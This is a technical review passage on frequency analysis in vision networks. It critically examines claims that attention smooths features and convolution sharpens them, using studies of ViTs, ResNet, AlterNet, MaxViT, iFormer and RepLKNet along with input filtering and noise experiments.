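*Spec²R* (Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with the centre amplitude by leaving out zero frequency and computing the average frequency of what remains. It covers only the three directions in which an image's final tokens vary most. In DeiT-III, a ViT trained with class labels, attention lowered this average or left it roughly unchanged, while the MLP layers in blocks 5 to 8 raised it. Two other ViTs trained with labels behaved similarly. In DINO, a ViT trained without labels, the average fell over the first seven blocks and did not recover. Smoothing by attention therefore looks robust, but whether the network as a whole smooths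 its features depends on training.

MLP layers raise high frequencies even though they never combine values from different positions. They can do this by combining channels. For example, subtracting a channel that holds (2, 2, 2, 2) from one that holds (3, 1, 3, 1) leaves (1, −1, 1, −1), a pure alternation. Nonlinear steps can also create new frequencies. ResNet-50 mixes channels and applies nonlinear steps in every block too, so a rising $\Delta$ there is weak evidence that its 3-by-3 kernels are high-pass filters.

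The highest frequency in a feature map's spectrum also corresponds to different image frequencies in the two networks. In a standard ViT, with its 14-by-14 token grid, it is 7 cycles per image. In ResNet-50, it falls from 28 cycles per image in the first stage, where the feature maps are 56 by 56, to about 3 in the last stage, where they are 7 by 7. The "high-frequency" features that ResNet-50 passes to its classifier are therefore very coarse patterns in the image.

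### From feature spectra to shape and texture

Park and Kim inferred from the spectra that low-frequency signals are informative to attention and high-frequency signals to convolution. To support this, they added random noise to the test images in one frequency band at a time and recorded the loss of accuracy. High-frequency noise reduced ResNet-50's accuracy but had little effect on the ViT, which was vulnerable to low-frequency noise. They reasoned that attention is biased towards shape and convolution towards texture, because low frequencies correspond to shape and high frequencies to texture.

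The step from features to images in this argument is shaky. Park and Kim plot feature frequencies and noise frequencies on the same scale from 0 to $\pi$, but $\pi$ means 112 cycles across a 224-pixel image and 7 cycles across a standard ViT's token grid. Each of their noise bands is about 11 cycles wide, so every frequency the token grid can represent fits into the lowest band. The measured smoothing and the measured robustness therefore involve different parts of the image's spectrum.

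Attention could still be responsible for the robustness to high-frequency noise. Fine random noise changes each token differently, so averaging tokens would cancel much of it. Fur affects neighbouring tokens in similar ways and would remain after averaging. A network can therefore resist high-frequency noise and still depend on high-frequency texture. Inferring reliance on shape or texture from frequency is also weak, because sharp outlines need high frequencies and some textures are coarse.

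*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a later paper with the same first author, provides the best test of the inference. It compared two ViT-B/16 models that differed in their training objective. One was trained to give similar representations to two altered views of an image (contrastive learning), and the other to reconstruct hidden patches (masked image modelling). The contrastive model's features had much less high-frequency amplitude than the other model's.

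Park and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each network's features and tested it on Stylized ImageNet, which contains photographs repainted in the textures of other pictures. The contrastive ViT depended more on shape than a ViT trained with labels, and the masked ViT depended more on texture. The masked ViT also lost more accuracy under high-frequency noise. Differences in the feature spectra therefore corresponded to differences in reliance on shape and texture and in sensitivity to noise, in the direction that Park and Kim had predicted.

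Architecture can't explain these differences, because it was the same in both networks. Both use softmax attention, so the low-pass theorem applies equally to them, yet one still learned texture-oriented, high-frequency features. The comparison also doesn't establish whether feature frequency causes a preference for shape, because the training objectives changed other properties too, such as the reach of attention, which was much longer in the later layers of the contrastive network.

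Researchers have nevertheless used the phrase and the measure to explain which image details a network captures. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) suggests that its results on filtered photographs may arise because attention repeatedly acts as a low-pass filter and convolution as a high-pass filter. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) measures the amplitude difference in models that process both images and text, and interprets its rise through the early and middle layers as a shift towards texture and edges. Both interpretations assume that high frequencies in a network's features correspond to fine detail in the image.

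### Local attention and AlterNet

Park and Kim tested whether the long reach of attention explains why transformers work, as many accounts claim. That explanation would also fit a preference for global structure. Using CIFAR-100, they divided each 32-pixel image into an 8-by-8 grid of patches and trained ViTs in which each token could attend to a 3-by-3 neighbourhood, a 5-by-5 neighbourhood or the whole grid. The 5-by-5 version did better than the global version on both the training and the test images. The 3-by-3 version, in which one attention step spans only 12 pixels, had about the same test error as the 5-by-5 version but was less robust to image corruption.

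Park and Kim concluded that attention helps mainly because its weights adapt to the image, and that attending over long distances can even hurt. Their explanation is that global attention made the training loss harder to minimize, because the loss had more directions of negative curvature early in training. Larger datasets reduced this problem, so the result may not hold for networks trained on far more data. The result also concerns accuracy, and they did not measure whether the local versions used different image frequencies.

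They based their hybrid network, AlterNet, on an experiment in which they removed single layers from trained networks. ResNet and Swin both work in stages, each a run of layers at one resolution. In ResNet, removing a convolution at the beginning of a stage did more damage than removing one at the end. In Swin, removing an MLP layer at the beginning of a stage or an attention layer at the end did the most damage.

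Park and Kim therefore started from ResNet-50 and replaced convolutional blocks with local attention blocks, working backwards from the end of the network and alternating between the two types. Whenever a new attention block failed to improve accuracy, they moved to the end of an earlier stage. The CIFAR-100 version has four attention blocks. Attention in the last stage raised accuracy considerably, and one block at the end of the second stage also helped, but two or more in the third stage lowered it. On CIFAR-100, where ordinary ViTs do poorly, the network outperformed the CNNs they compared it with. A version with six attention blocks performed about as well as Swin on ImageNet.

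AlterNet is good evidence that convolution and attention complement each other. It is less clear that this is because convolution sharpens and attention smooths. Park and Kim point out that even a fixed 2-by-2 blur improves the accuracy and robustness of CNNs, which suggests that smoothing is part of the benefit. But attention also uses weights that depend on the image, and Park and Kim did not separate the two effects by testing an AlterNet with fixed blurs in place of attention.

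### Which image frequencies can be read from the features

*Beyond Compression* tests whether a simple formula can recover an image's frequencies from a network's features, whereas feature spectra describe patterns on the network's internal grid. The researchers converted 10,000 ImageNet photographs to greyscale and divided the spectrum of each into 12 bands, with each band's upper limit about 1.5 times its lower one. For every band, they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's features, to predict the band's share of the image's energy. Accessibility is the correlation between predicted and true shares on images the probe had not seen.

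The study tested three ViTs without changing their weights: two versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The table gives the correlation averaged over the 12 bands.

| Network | Patch embedding | Middle layer | Last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
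| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Accessibility peaked in the middle of each network for every frequency band, then fell by 17% to 27% by the last layer. The drop was about the same for low and high frequencies. If attention gradually erased fine image detail, accessibility should have fallen much more in the high bands.

The low values at the patch embedding are only weak evidence that it acts as a low-pass filter, though *Beyond Compression* treats them as consistent with one. The researchers averaged the embedded patches before probing them. With 14-pixel patches, that average cancels every wave in a 224-pixel image except those at multiples of 16 cycles. The average is also a linear function of the pixels, whereas energy depends on their squares. For example, swapping light and dark in a pattern of stripes reverses its contribution to the average but leaves its energy unchanged.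 A linear probe would therefore do badly even if the embedding had kept every detail.

CLIP's last step shortens the representation, from 1,024 numbers to 768 in the larger version, and any shortening may lose information. To control for this in the output column, the researchers subtracted the average loss from 20 random projections to the same length from the real network's loss. The difference was close to zero in every band, so CLIP's learned projection doesn't favour coarse or fine structure.

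DINOv2 has no such shortening, and its control was a random rotation of the features. In this model, going from the average of the patch tokens to the class token (an extra token that collects a summary of the image) did reduce accessibility, by roughly 22% at low to middle frequencies and 10% at high ones. A low-pass filter would reduce it more at high frequencies.

All three networks are ViTs, so these results can't show whether CNNs retain more fine detail than ViTs. The probes recover only how much energy a band has, not where the edges or hairs are. A probe might predict that energy just from the network's representation of the type of scene, because a forest usually has more fine detail than an empty sky.

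### Swapping signs and phases between images

Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, changed the features and observed the effect on the prediction, which is closer to measuring what a network uses. The experiment adapts a classic demonstration by Oppenheim and Lim, in which a picture made from the amplitudes of one photograph and the phases of another looks like the one that supplied the phases. Yıldırım applied the same idea to hidden layers. For two images $A$ and $B$ of different classes, the mixed features are

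$$\tilde h_A=|h_A|\,\phi(h_B)$$

where $|h_A|$ is the size of each feature value for image $A$ and $\phi(h_B)$ is the phase of the corresponding value for image $B$. The network then finishes its computation from the mixed features, and the experiment records which image's class it predicts.

"Phase" means different things in different networks. In PRISM2D, whose features are complex numbers, every value has a phase. An ordinary real feature has only a sign, plus or minus, but a Fourier transform across the grid gives waves that have phases. Yıldırım exchanged these Fourier phases in GFNet, which mixes positions with learned filters in the frequency domain, and in ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 (only for the patch tokens in the ViT). Yıldırım also swapped signs in all three networks.

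When signs or phases were swapped within 2,488 pairs of images at the last block, the prediction followed the image that supplied them 91% of the time for the ViT, 88% for ResNet-50, 76% for PRISM2D and 75% for GFNet. The effect began in the first block of the ViT, but only in the last few blocks of ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 figure comes from swapping signs just before the step at the end of each block that sets negative values to zero. ResNet-50 at first seemed unaffected because no minus signs remain to swap after that step.

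Replacing each image's feature magnitudes with an average over many images left the ViT above 90% accuracy, close to its normal 93%, but reduced ResNet-50 almost to chance. This difference is mostly due to where the experiment intervened. ResNet-50's features were replaced after all negative values had been removed, when magnitude was the only information they contained.

A high score for the sign donor is also unsurprising, because vectors with matching signs tend to point in similar directions. Suppose the features of image $A$ are (3, −1, 2, −4) and those of image $B$ are (−2, 5, −1, −3). Combining $A$'s absolute values with $B$'s signs gives (−3, 1, −2, −4). The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.73 between the mixture and $B$ but only 0.07 between the mixture and $A$. Yıldırım measured similarities of 0.7 to 0.8 to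 the donor in the real networks but relies on the changed predictions as evidence instead. However, a classifier that responds to the direction of its input would tend to predict the sign donor's class whatever it had learned.

Yıldırım swapped the Fourier phases of whole feature maps between images in ResNet-50. For swaps near the second block, about 70% of predictions followed the image that supplied the phases, and this share declined with depth. The spatial arrangement of features therefore had a strong influence early in the network, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a CNN only collects textures. In later blocks, the class information moved into the average of each feature map. Swapping those averages just before the final pooling step transferred the class in 93% of cases, as it had to, because the classifier receives only the averages.

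In the experiment, the architectures differed in how early the signs determine the class. Yıldırım suggests this could explain why CNNs lean more towards texture than attention models do, but concedes that for signs the link is only a loose analogy. The sign of a single feature has no spatial frequency, and the Fourier swaps exchanged phases at all frequencies together, so neither test separates coarse structure from fine detail. The ViT also has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, and both models used publicly available weights that may have been trained differently.

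### Strong signals and useful signals

The amplitude of a signal inside a network doesn't necessarily show how important the signal is. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and got both right on every test example. In the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, although the task required both equally. A frequency band with a tenth of another band's energy in a feature map could likewise matter just as much to the decision.

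However, according to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, these imbalances in strength affect which features a model uses when it later learns a new classification task.

A network can also amplify frequencies that it hardly needs. Wróbel and colleagues found that MLP layers raise feature frequencies in ViTs trained with labels, then fine-tuned three such networks with a penalty on that rise. They updated only the MLP layers and the classifier, and used another loss term to keep the predictions close to the original ones. The fine-tuning took about 1,300 steps and used less than 7% of ImageNet's training images. DeiT-III's accuracy fell from 83.79% to 83.36%, and the other two networks lost less. Fine-tuning raised DeiT-III's accuracy from 17.8% to 41.5% under adversarial changes of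 at most 0.3 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel.

Most of the suppressed variation was evidently unnecessary for classifying ordinary photographs, and it may have made the network easier to attack. DeiT-III could lose only so much variation, or at least tolerate only so strong a penalty. When Wróbel and colleagues made the penalty ten times heavier relative to the term that preserved the predictions, accuracy dropped to 71.7%. The penalty acted only on variation across the token grid, so the fine-tuned networks could still have used image texture, such as a cat's fur, to recognize objects.

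## Architecture experiments: MaxViT and other networks that combine local and global processing

Park and Kim built AlterNet from convolution and attention because their measurements suggested that convolution sharpens features and attention smooths them. MaxViT combines the same two operations, but Tu and colleagues did this so that every stage of the network could mix information across the whole image with less computation than full attention requires. Attention restricted to local windows, as in Swin, also takes less computation, but they note that it tends to underfit very large datasets.

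### Inside a MaxViT block

For a 224-pixel image, two 3-by-3 convolutions first produce a 112-by-112 feature map. Four stages built from the same kind of block follow. The first block of each stage halves the resolution, giving maps of 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions on a side. In the first stage, each token stands for a 4-by-4 square of pixels, so the map can represent frequencies up to 28 cycles per image, four times the limit of a standard ViT's token grid.

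Each block starts with a convolution module called MBConv, which Tu and colleagues define in their supplement. A 1-by-1 convolution, which mixes channels at each position separately, expands the number of channels fourfold. A 3-by-3 depthwise convolution then filters each channel with its own kernel. Next, a "squeeze-and-excitation" step averages each channel over the whole map and uses the averages to compute a multiplier for every channel, so even this "local" part of the block uses some global information. Another 1-by-1 convolution reduces the number of channels, and the module adds its input to the result.

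Next, window attention divides the 56-by-56 map into 64 windows of 7 by 7 adjacent tokens. Each token attends only to tokens in its own window, which is 28 pixels wide.

Grid attention then divides the same 3,136 tokens into 64 groups, again of 49 tokens each, but spread over the whole image. One group consists of the tokens in rows 1, 9, 17 and so on up to 49, and in the same columns, so neighboring members are eight positions (32 pixels) apart. The other groups have the same spacing but start at a different row or column. Each token attends to the other members of its group. Both kinds of attention add a learned bias that depends on the relative position of two tokens, and a feed-forward layer follows each.

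Full attention on this map would compare every token with every token, for a total of 3,136 × 3,136, or about 9.8 million, comparisons per head. Window attention and grid attention each need 3,136 × 49, or about 154,000, so together they need 1/32 as many as full attention. Doubling the image's width and height multiplies the number of comparisons by 16 for full attention but only by four for window and grid attention.

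Attention in a single block doesn't quite connect the whole image. Seven tokens spaced eight apart fall into only seven of the eight columns of windows, and likewise for the rows, so a token can draw on 49 of the 64 windows. Attention in the stage's second block connects the rest. The grid spacing shrinks from eight tokens to four, two and one in later stages. On the final 7-by-7 map, window attention and grid attention each cover all 49 tokens, so both are full attention.

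### What each part could do to frequencies

Tu and colleagues did not measure how these parts treat different frequencies. We can infer some of what each part could do from the design, but not what a trained MaxViT does.

The depthwise convolution can learn a low-pass or a high-pass filter, like any small kernel. When it also halves the resolution, detail too fine for the smaller map turns into coarser detail unless the kernel blurs it first. On a map of 28 positions, for example, a wave of 20 cycles per image has the same values as a wave of 8 cycles.

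The simplest case for attention is a head that weights all 49 tokens in its window or group equally. The table shows how much of a vertical stripe pattern on the first-stage map would remain after this averaging.

| Cycles per image | After window attention | After grid attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 97% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 14 | up to 14% | 100% |
| 28 | up to 14% | 100% |

Window attention behaves like a low-pass filter. A wave of one cycle per image hardly changes within a seven-token window, so averaging over the window leaves it almost intact. A wave of eight cycles per image completes exactly one cycle in each window, so averaging cancels it out.

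Grid attention does nearly the reverse. Stripes at 14 cycles per image repeat every four tokens, so the tokens in a group, which are spaced eight apart, all have the same value, and averaging them changes nothing. The same holds at 7, 21 and 28 cycles. But a gradual change from light to dark and back across the image gives seven different values along each row of the group, and averaging removes it. The part of MaxViT that spans the whole image could therefore flatten coarse structure and let some very fine patterns through.

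Trained heads may use unequal weights, and the residual connection adds back whatever attention removed. The network can also detect the fine stripes, because neighbouring groups contain different parts of them and the convolution and window attention both compare adjacent tokens. Still, the reasoning shows that global attention is not the same as low-frequency processing, and that MaxViT's layout alone gives no reason to expect it to rely on low frequencies.

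### MaxViT's accuracy and ablations

Tu and colleagues reported in 2022 that the largest MaxViT trained only on ImageNet scored 85.2% on 224-pixel images and 86.7% after fine-tuning on 512-pixel images. The second figure comes from their results table; their abstract gives 86.5%. They described the 512-pixel result as a record for ordinary training on ImageNet. The smallest version, MaxViT-T, scored 83.6% with 31 million parameters, compared with 83.0% for Swin-S with 50 million. With additional training on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images, the best MaxViT reached 89.5%.

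These comparisons between networks may partly reflect different training recipes. Tu and colleagues also removed or rearranged parts of MaxViT-T and retrained it, and these ablations are better evidence about the design. The complete network scored 83.62%, and the table gives the percentage accuracy after a change to a single stage.

| Change | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
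| Grid attention removed | 83.36 | 83.38 | 83.00 | – |
| Grid attention replaced by window attention | 83.49 | 83.41 | 83.40 | – |
| MBConv removed | 83.24 | 83.02 | 82.65 | 83.09 |

Removing grid attention also makes the network smaller, so replacing it with a second round of window attention is the fairer test. This replacement keeps the number of parameters and the amount of computation the same, and lowers accuracy by only 0.13 to 0.23 percentage points. On ImageNet's 50,000 evaluation images, 0.13 points is 65 images. Tu and colleagues report one score per variant and no spread over repeated training runs, so an effect this small could be partly chance, although the replacement lowered accuracy at all three stages.

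Removing the convolution lowered accuracy more, particularly in stage 3, where more of the network was removed because that stage has five blocks and the others have two. Tu and colleagues also point out that the depthwise convolution gives the attention layers position information, so MaxViT doesn't need a separate position encoding. The drop in accuracy could therefore come from losing position information, capacity or local detail.

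The position of the convolution matters more than the order of the two attention types. With convolution first, the two possible orders of window and grid attention scored 83.62% and 83.54%. With convolution in the middle or at the end, all four orders scored between 83.02% and 83.08%. Tu and colleagues suggest that it helps to extract local patterns before combining them globally. When they used the blocks to generate images, however, the reverse order worked better. Starting with grid attention and ending with convolution gave an FID of 30.77, compared with 31.40 for the classifier's order (FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better). They suggest that image generation benefits from producing the overall structure before the details.

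Tu and colleagues also tried running window and grid attention in parallel instead of one after the other. The parallel version of MaxViT-T was about 12% larger but scored 0.98 points lower, and the gap grew to 1.63 points for the largest model. They tuned the parallel models only roughly.

These experiments all measure accuracy, so they show that convolution and the two kinds of attention complement each other, but not which frequencies the finished network relies on. The paper's tests of MaxViT on classification, object detection, rating photographs for beauty and image generation don't measure this either. That evidence has to come from other work, such as studies of attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction.

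### Networks designed around frequency

Other networks were designed with frequency in mind. In *Inception Transformer*, Si, Yu and colleagues (2022) argued that attention captures low frequencies well but weakens high ones, and that a transformer therefore needs a separate path for fine detail. They cited Park and Kim's measurements as support.

The iFormer network splits the channels of each layer into two sets. One set goes through self-attention. Half of the other set goes through a 3-by-3 depthwise convolution, and the remaining half goes through 3-by-3 max pooling, which replaces each value with the largest in its neighbourhood. The layer then rejoins all the channels and mixes them.

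The split changes with depth, on the assumption that early layers need more detail and late layers more global structure. In the small version, convolution and max pooling receive two thirds of the channels in the first stage and half in the second. Their share then falls from 30% to 10% over the third stage and is one twelfth in the last. Si and colleagues call this gradual shift a frequency ramp.

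iFormer-S scored 83.4% on ImageNet with 20 million parameters, while Swin-T, with 29 million, scored 81.3%. For the ablations, Si and colleagues trained each variant for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 300. With attention alone, the network scored 80.8%. Adding max pooling raised this to 81.0%, and adding convolution as well raised it to 81.2%, with slightly less computation than attention alone. The ramp had a larger effect. With a constant split or with a ramp in the opposite direction, the network scored only 80.7% and 80.5%.

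Unlike the MaxViT paper, this one includes Fourier spectra. The spectra of the attention path were concentrated at low frequencies, and those of the other two paths contained more high frequencies. This matches the intended roles of the paths, but the difference is partly built into the design. In the first two stages, the attention path saves computation by averaging neighbouring tokens before attention and copying the results back afterwards, so it would smooth its input even if the attention step did nothing.

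Max pooling is also an odd choice for a "high-frequency" path. It turns a row of alternating values (1, −1, 1, −1), the highest possible frequency, into a constant row (1, 1, 1, 1), because every neighbourhood contains a 1. On other inputs it keeps sharp borders or creates new ones, which may explain the measured spectra. Because max pooling is nonlinear, it has no fixed gain for each frequency, so labels such as "high-pass" don't fit it in general.

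Si and colleagues also found that high frequencies were stronger in layer 6 of iFormer-S than in layer 18. However, these layers have token grids of different sizes, so their spectra cover different image frequencies. The spectrum for layer 6, at the end of the second stage, extends to 14 cycles per image, while the one for layer 18, at the end of the fourth, extends only to about 3.

The ramp's advantage has at least two possible explanations besides frequency. Early layers have more tokens, each drawing on a smaller part of the image, so local operations may build useful features there more efficiently than attention. Attention may also work better once each token describes an object part. An experiment to isolate frequency would have to keep the convolution path and restrict its kernels to low-pass filters. If accuracy stayed the same, the benefit would come from locality. Si and colleagues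 did not run such a test, and they name the hand-picked channel shares as a limitation of their design.

The two papers also seem to disagree about layout, though their experiments aren't directly comparable. Si and colleagues criticize networks that apply convolution and attention one after the other, because each layer then handles only one kind of information. Tu and colleagues found a serial layout clearly better than a parallel one, but their parallel MaxViT placed two kinds of attention side by side, whereas iFormer places attention beside convolution.

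Later designs often use frequency labels without testing them. In *FMViT*, Tan, Geng and Xie (2023) feed the outputs of an attention module and three successive convolution blocks into one layer. They call the convolution blocks high-pass filters and the attention module a low-pass filter. But the design doesn't constrain the convolution blocks to learn high-pass kernels, so the description is an assumption about what training will produce.

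In 2025, Yun and colleagues used their simulations of kernel size to design SPANetV2. Each layer of this network divides its channels into four groups and applies kernels of width 3, 5, 7 and 9. It then transforms the result into frequencies, multiplies each one by a learned number between 0 and 1, and transforms it back. The small convolutional version scored 83.4%. Without the learned frequency weights it scored 83.2%, and with any single kernel size it scored 83.1% or 83.2%. These losses are smaller than one would expect if wide kernels supplied low frequencies, narrow kernels supplied high ones, and both were essential. Replacing the later layers with attention and a mixture of attention and convolution made a larger difference, raising the score to 83.9%.

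Their comparison of feature spectra is more informative, because the networks had the same overall layout and augmentations and differed mainly in how they mix tokens. High frequencies weakened towards the end of every network, including ConvFormer, which uses only convolution. In the middle layers, high frequencies declined gradually in ConvFormer but rose in CAFormer, which uses attention in its later stages. This is hard to reconcile with the simple rule that convolution sharpens and attention smooths.

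*RecConv* (2024) reports a test of five networks on filtered photographs, including versions of RecNeXt, its own network designed for several frequencies. RecNeXt-A3 recognized 76.3% of high-pass filtered images, the highest score of the five. RecNeXt-M3 recognized 66.0%, less than the 69.5% of RepViT-M1.1, which has a different design. Two networks from the same multi-frequency family can evidently differ more from each other on these images than from unrelated designs. On low-pass filtered images, all five networks scored between 41.6% and 43.6%.

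### Large kernels without attention

Attention differs from ordinary convolution in two ways that might each make a network favour global structure. It averages using positive weights that depend on the image, and it lets each position use information from far away. Large convolution kernels separate the two properties, because they widen the field of view but keep fixed weights that can be positive or negative.

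Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, built a CNN called RepLKNet on this principle. It largely follows Swin's layout but replaces attention with depthwise convolutions, whose kernels are 31, 29, 27 and 13 positions wide in the four stages. In the first stage, a kernel covers 124 of the 224 pixels across an image. In the last two stages, where the maps are 14-by-14 and 7-by-7, the kernels are just wide enough to reach from any corner to the opposite one, so convolution has the same reach as full attention.

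Such kernels are practical because each one filters only a single channel. They added 10% to the parameters and 19% to the computation of a network with 3-by-3 kernels throughout. Ding and colleagues trained versions with different kernels for 120 epochs under the same recipe, then fine-tuned them on ADE20K, where a network must assign a category to every pixel of a scene. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

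| Kernel widths in the four stages | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 82.11 | 46.05 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 82.73 | 48.05 |
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 83.02 | 48.35 |
| 31, 29, 27, 13 | 83.07 | 49.17 |

On ImageNet, nearly all of the gain comes from increasing the kernel width to 13, while performance at labelling whole scenes keeps improving with wider kernels. An ImageNet score can therefore fail to show differences in how networks use an image. *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024), a follow-up paper, recommends judging large-kernel networks on other tasks.

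Large kernels also need help with fine detail. In a small CNN called MobileNet V2, widening the kernels from 3 to 13 raised accuracy from 71.8% to 72.5%. When Ding and colleagues removed the residual connections, the wide kernels reached only 54.0% and the narrow ones 68.7%. They observed that without these connections the network has difficulty capturing local detail. They also trained a small kernel in parallel with each large one and merged the two afterwards, which raised the accuracy of the 13-wide version to 73.2%. In the trained kernels they inspected, the largest weights were at the centre. A wide kernel thus adds distant information to a local filter and does not turn into a uniform blur. (They added up the absolute values of the weights, so the result doesn't reveal whether the centres act as low-pass or high-pass filters.)

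Sparse kernels were a poor substitute for dense ones. A 3-by-3 kernel whose nine weights are four positions apart reaches as far as a 9-by-9 kernel, but MobileNet V2 scored 57.2% with the sparse kernels and 72.7% with the dense ones. With weights six positions apart, accuracy fell to 51.2%. MaxViT's grid attention also samples sparsely. It works only in combination with the convolution and window attention before it, and this result suggests that is because they have already gathered information from the tokens the grid skips.

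Larger kernels widen a network's field of view more effectively than extra layers do. Ding and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the effective receptive field, the region of the image that noticeably influences a feature, grows in proportion to kernel width but only with the square root of depth. By that rule, matching one layer of 31-wide kernels takes about 107 layers of 3-wide kernels. They also measured how strongly each pixel influences the centre of the final feature map. Half of the influence came from a central area covering 3.2% of the image in ResNet-101, 3.9% in ResNet-152, which has 51 more layers, and 43.2% in RepLKNet.

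Ding and colleagues measured shape bias to find out whether the wider view changes decisions. The test uses images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a clock with the texture of an elephant. Shape bias is the proportion of decisions that match the shape, out of all those that match either the shape or the texture. RepLKNet had a higher shape bias than Swin, even though it has no attention. The version with 3-by-3 kernels had almost the same shape bias as ResNet-152. Ding and colleagues concluded that shape bias depends on the effective receptive field, not on the particular form of self-attention.

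The evidence that a high shape bias doesn't require attention is solid. In Yun and colleagues' comparison, too, two networks that use learned frequency filters had a stronger shape bias than both ConvFormer and the attention hybrid CAFormer. It is less certain that the receptive field is the cause. Training length may contribute to the contrast in shape bias between kernel sizes, because the main RepLKNet trained for 300 epochs and the versions in the kernel-size comparison for 120. Ding and colleagues also did not filter the test images, so their experiment doesn't show which frequencies the networks used. A wide kernel can compare two sharp edges on opposite sides of an object, which would use both global shape and high frequencies.

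Later results on receptive fields are mixed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) measured sensitivity to shape and to texture separately in a range of CNNs. Networks with a larger theoretical receptive field (all the pixels that could influence a feature) were more sensitive to shape (rank correlation 0.94), and those with a smaller one were more sensitive to texture (correlation 0.91). The networks also differ in other ways, so these correlations alone can't show that receptive field size causes the difference in sensitivity.

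*CAM Back Again* (2024) compared three families of recent CNNs and found no simple relation between effective receptive field and shape bias. ConvNeXt had the largest effective receptive field, followed by SLaK and RepLKNet, but SLaK had the strongest shape bias, followed by ConvNeXt and RepLKNet. This is weak evidence against a general trend, because there were only three families and only two of them changed places. The comparison does show that kernel width is a poor predictor of the effective receptive field, since ConvNeXt's kernels are only 7 wide, while SLaK's are up to 61 wide.

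The same study also examined images that combined the shape of a clock with the texture of another class. In most of the networks, the effective receptive field was larger for images classified as clocks than for those classified by their texture. The effective receptive field therefore varies from image to image even though the network's kernels stay the same, and its size may result partly from which features the network responds to.

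## Tests that remove or disturb chosen frequencies in the input

A more direct way to find out which image frequencies a network relies on is to alter them and measure how much accuracy falls. Experimenters transform the test images into frequencies, alter one band, transform the images back and run a trained classifier on them. The bands are defined on the image itself, not on a token grid or feature map, so the results for a CNN and a transformer are on the same scale.

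Some tests filter the image, either removing a band of frequencies to see whether the network needs it or keeping only that band to see whether it is enough on its own. The two results can differ because photographs contain redundant information. If either the outline or the fur is enough to identify a cat, a network that uses both may lose little accuracy when one is removed.

Other tests, such as Park and Kim's, add noise in one frequency band without removing anything from the photograph. *The Shape of Events* (2026) repeats their test with eleven bands. For each band, it filters random noise to keep only the frequencies in that band, then adds the result to the photograph. Low-frequency noise makes brightness vary gradually across the picture, and high-frequency noise looks like grain. Vision scientists use a similar method, critical-band masking, to test people.

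Filter tests and noise tests have opposite biases. If an image's amplitude falls as one over frequency, the band from 1 to 12 cycles per image holds about 24 times as much energy as the band from 101 to 112, so removing the low band changes the picture far more. Noise of equal strength in every band disturbs the high bands more, because the image has less content there. Relative to the image content at the same frequency, a noise wave at 56 cycles is seven times as strong as one at 8 cycles. Even a network with no preference could therefore seem to rely on low frequencies in a filter test and on high frequencies in a noise test.

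### Early tests on convolutional networks

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, filtered images mildly enough that people could still recognize the objects. For the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, they kept only frequencies up to 11 cycles per image, about 37% of the total. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ordinary images misclassified 5.2% of the unfiltered test images and 23.4% of the filtered ones. On SVHN's house numbers, filtering with a cut-off of 4.25 cycles raised the error from 1.9% to 8.3%. A 92-layer network gave similar results.

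Jo and Bengio also tested a filter that removed a random tenth of the waves, at any frequency, and it raised the error on CIFAR-10 to 11.3%. The network was evidently sensitive to unusual image statistics in general, which fits their conclusion that CNNs learn superficial regularities of their training images. Later papers, however, often cite their experiment as evidence that CNNs are biased towards high frequencies.

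The best-known demonstration is in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one that proved the low-pass theorem. They split eight CIFAR-10 images into low- and high-frequency parts at 12 cycles per image and tested a ResNet-18 on each part. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original and the high-frequency part is barely visible, but the network classified all eight images correctly from the high-frequency part and incorrectly from the low-frequency part.

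These images show that a CNN can base a decision on detail that people hardly see. They don't show how often this happens, because Wang, Wu and colleagues selected them to illustrate the point. In the same paper, ResNet had a weaker tendency to use high frequencies than the older designs LeNet, AlexNet and VGG.

"High frequency" also means something different on such small images. A 32-pixel row can hold at most 16 cycles, so a cut-off of 11 or 12 removes only the top of the range. A row of a 224-pixel photograph can hold 112, so a wave of 12 cycles is still coarse structure there. If the same object fills both images, the "imperceptible" detail in the CIFAR-10 image corresponds to parts that are easy to see in the larger one. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore weak evidence that CNNs depend on the finest detail of full-sized photographs.

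### Heat maps for single waves

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured sensitivity to individual waves. They added a single wave of fixed strength to the test images, recorded the error rate and repeated this for waves of other frequencies and directions. A Fourier heat map shows the error rates on a grid, with the lowest frequencies at the centre. In the ImageNet test, the wave raised and lowered each colour channel by up to about a tenth of its full range.

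A ResNet-50 with ordinary training was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. However, the ImageNet heat map covers only the central 63 by 63 frequencies, which go up to 31 cycles per image in each direction, just over a quarter of the 112-cycle limit.

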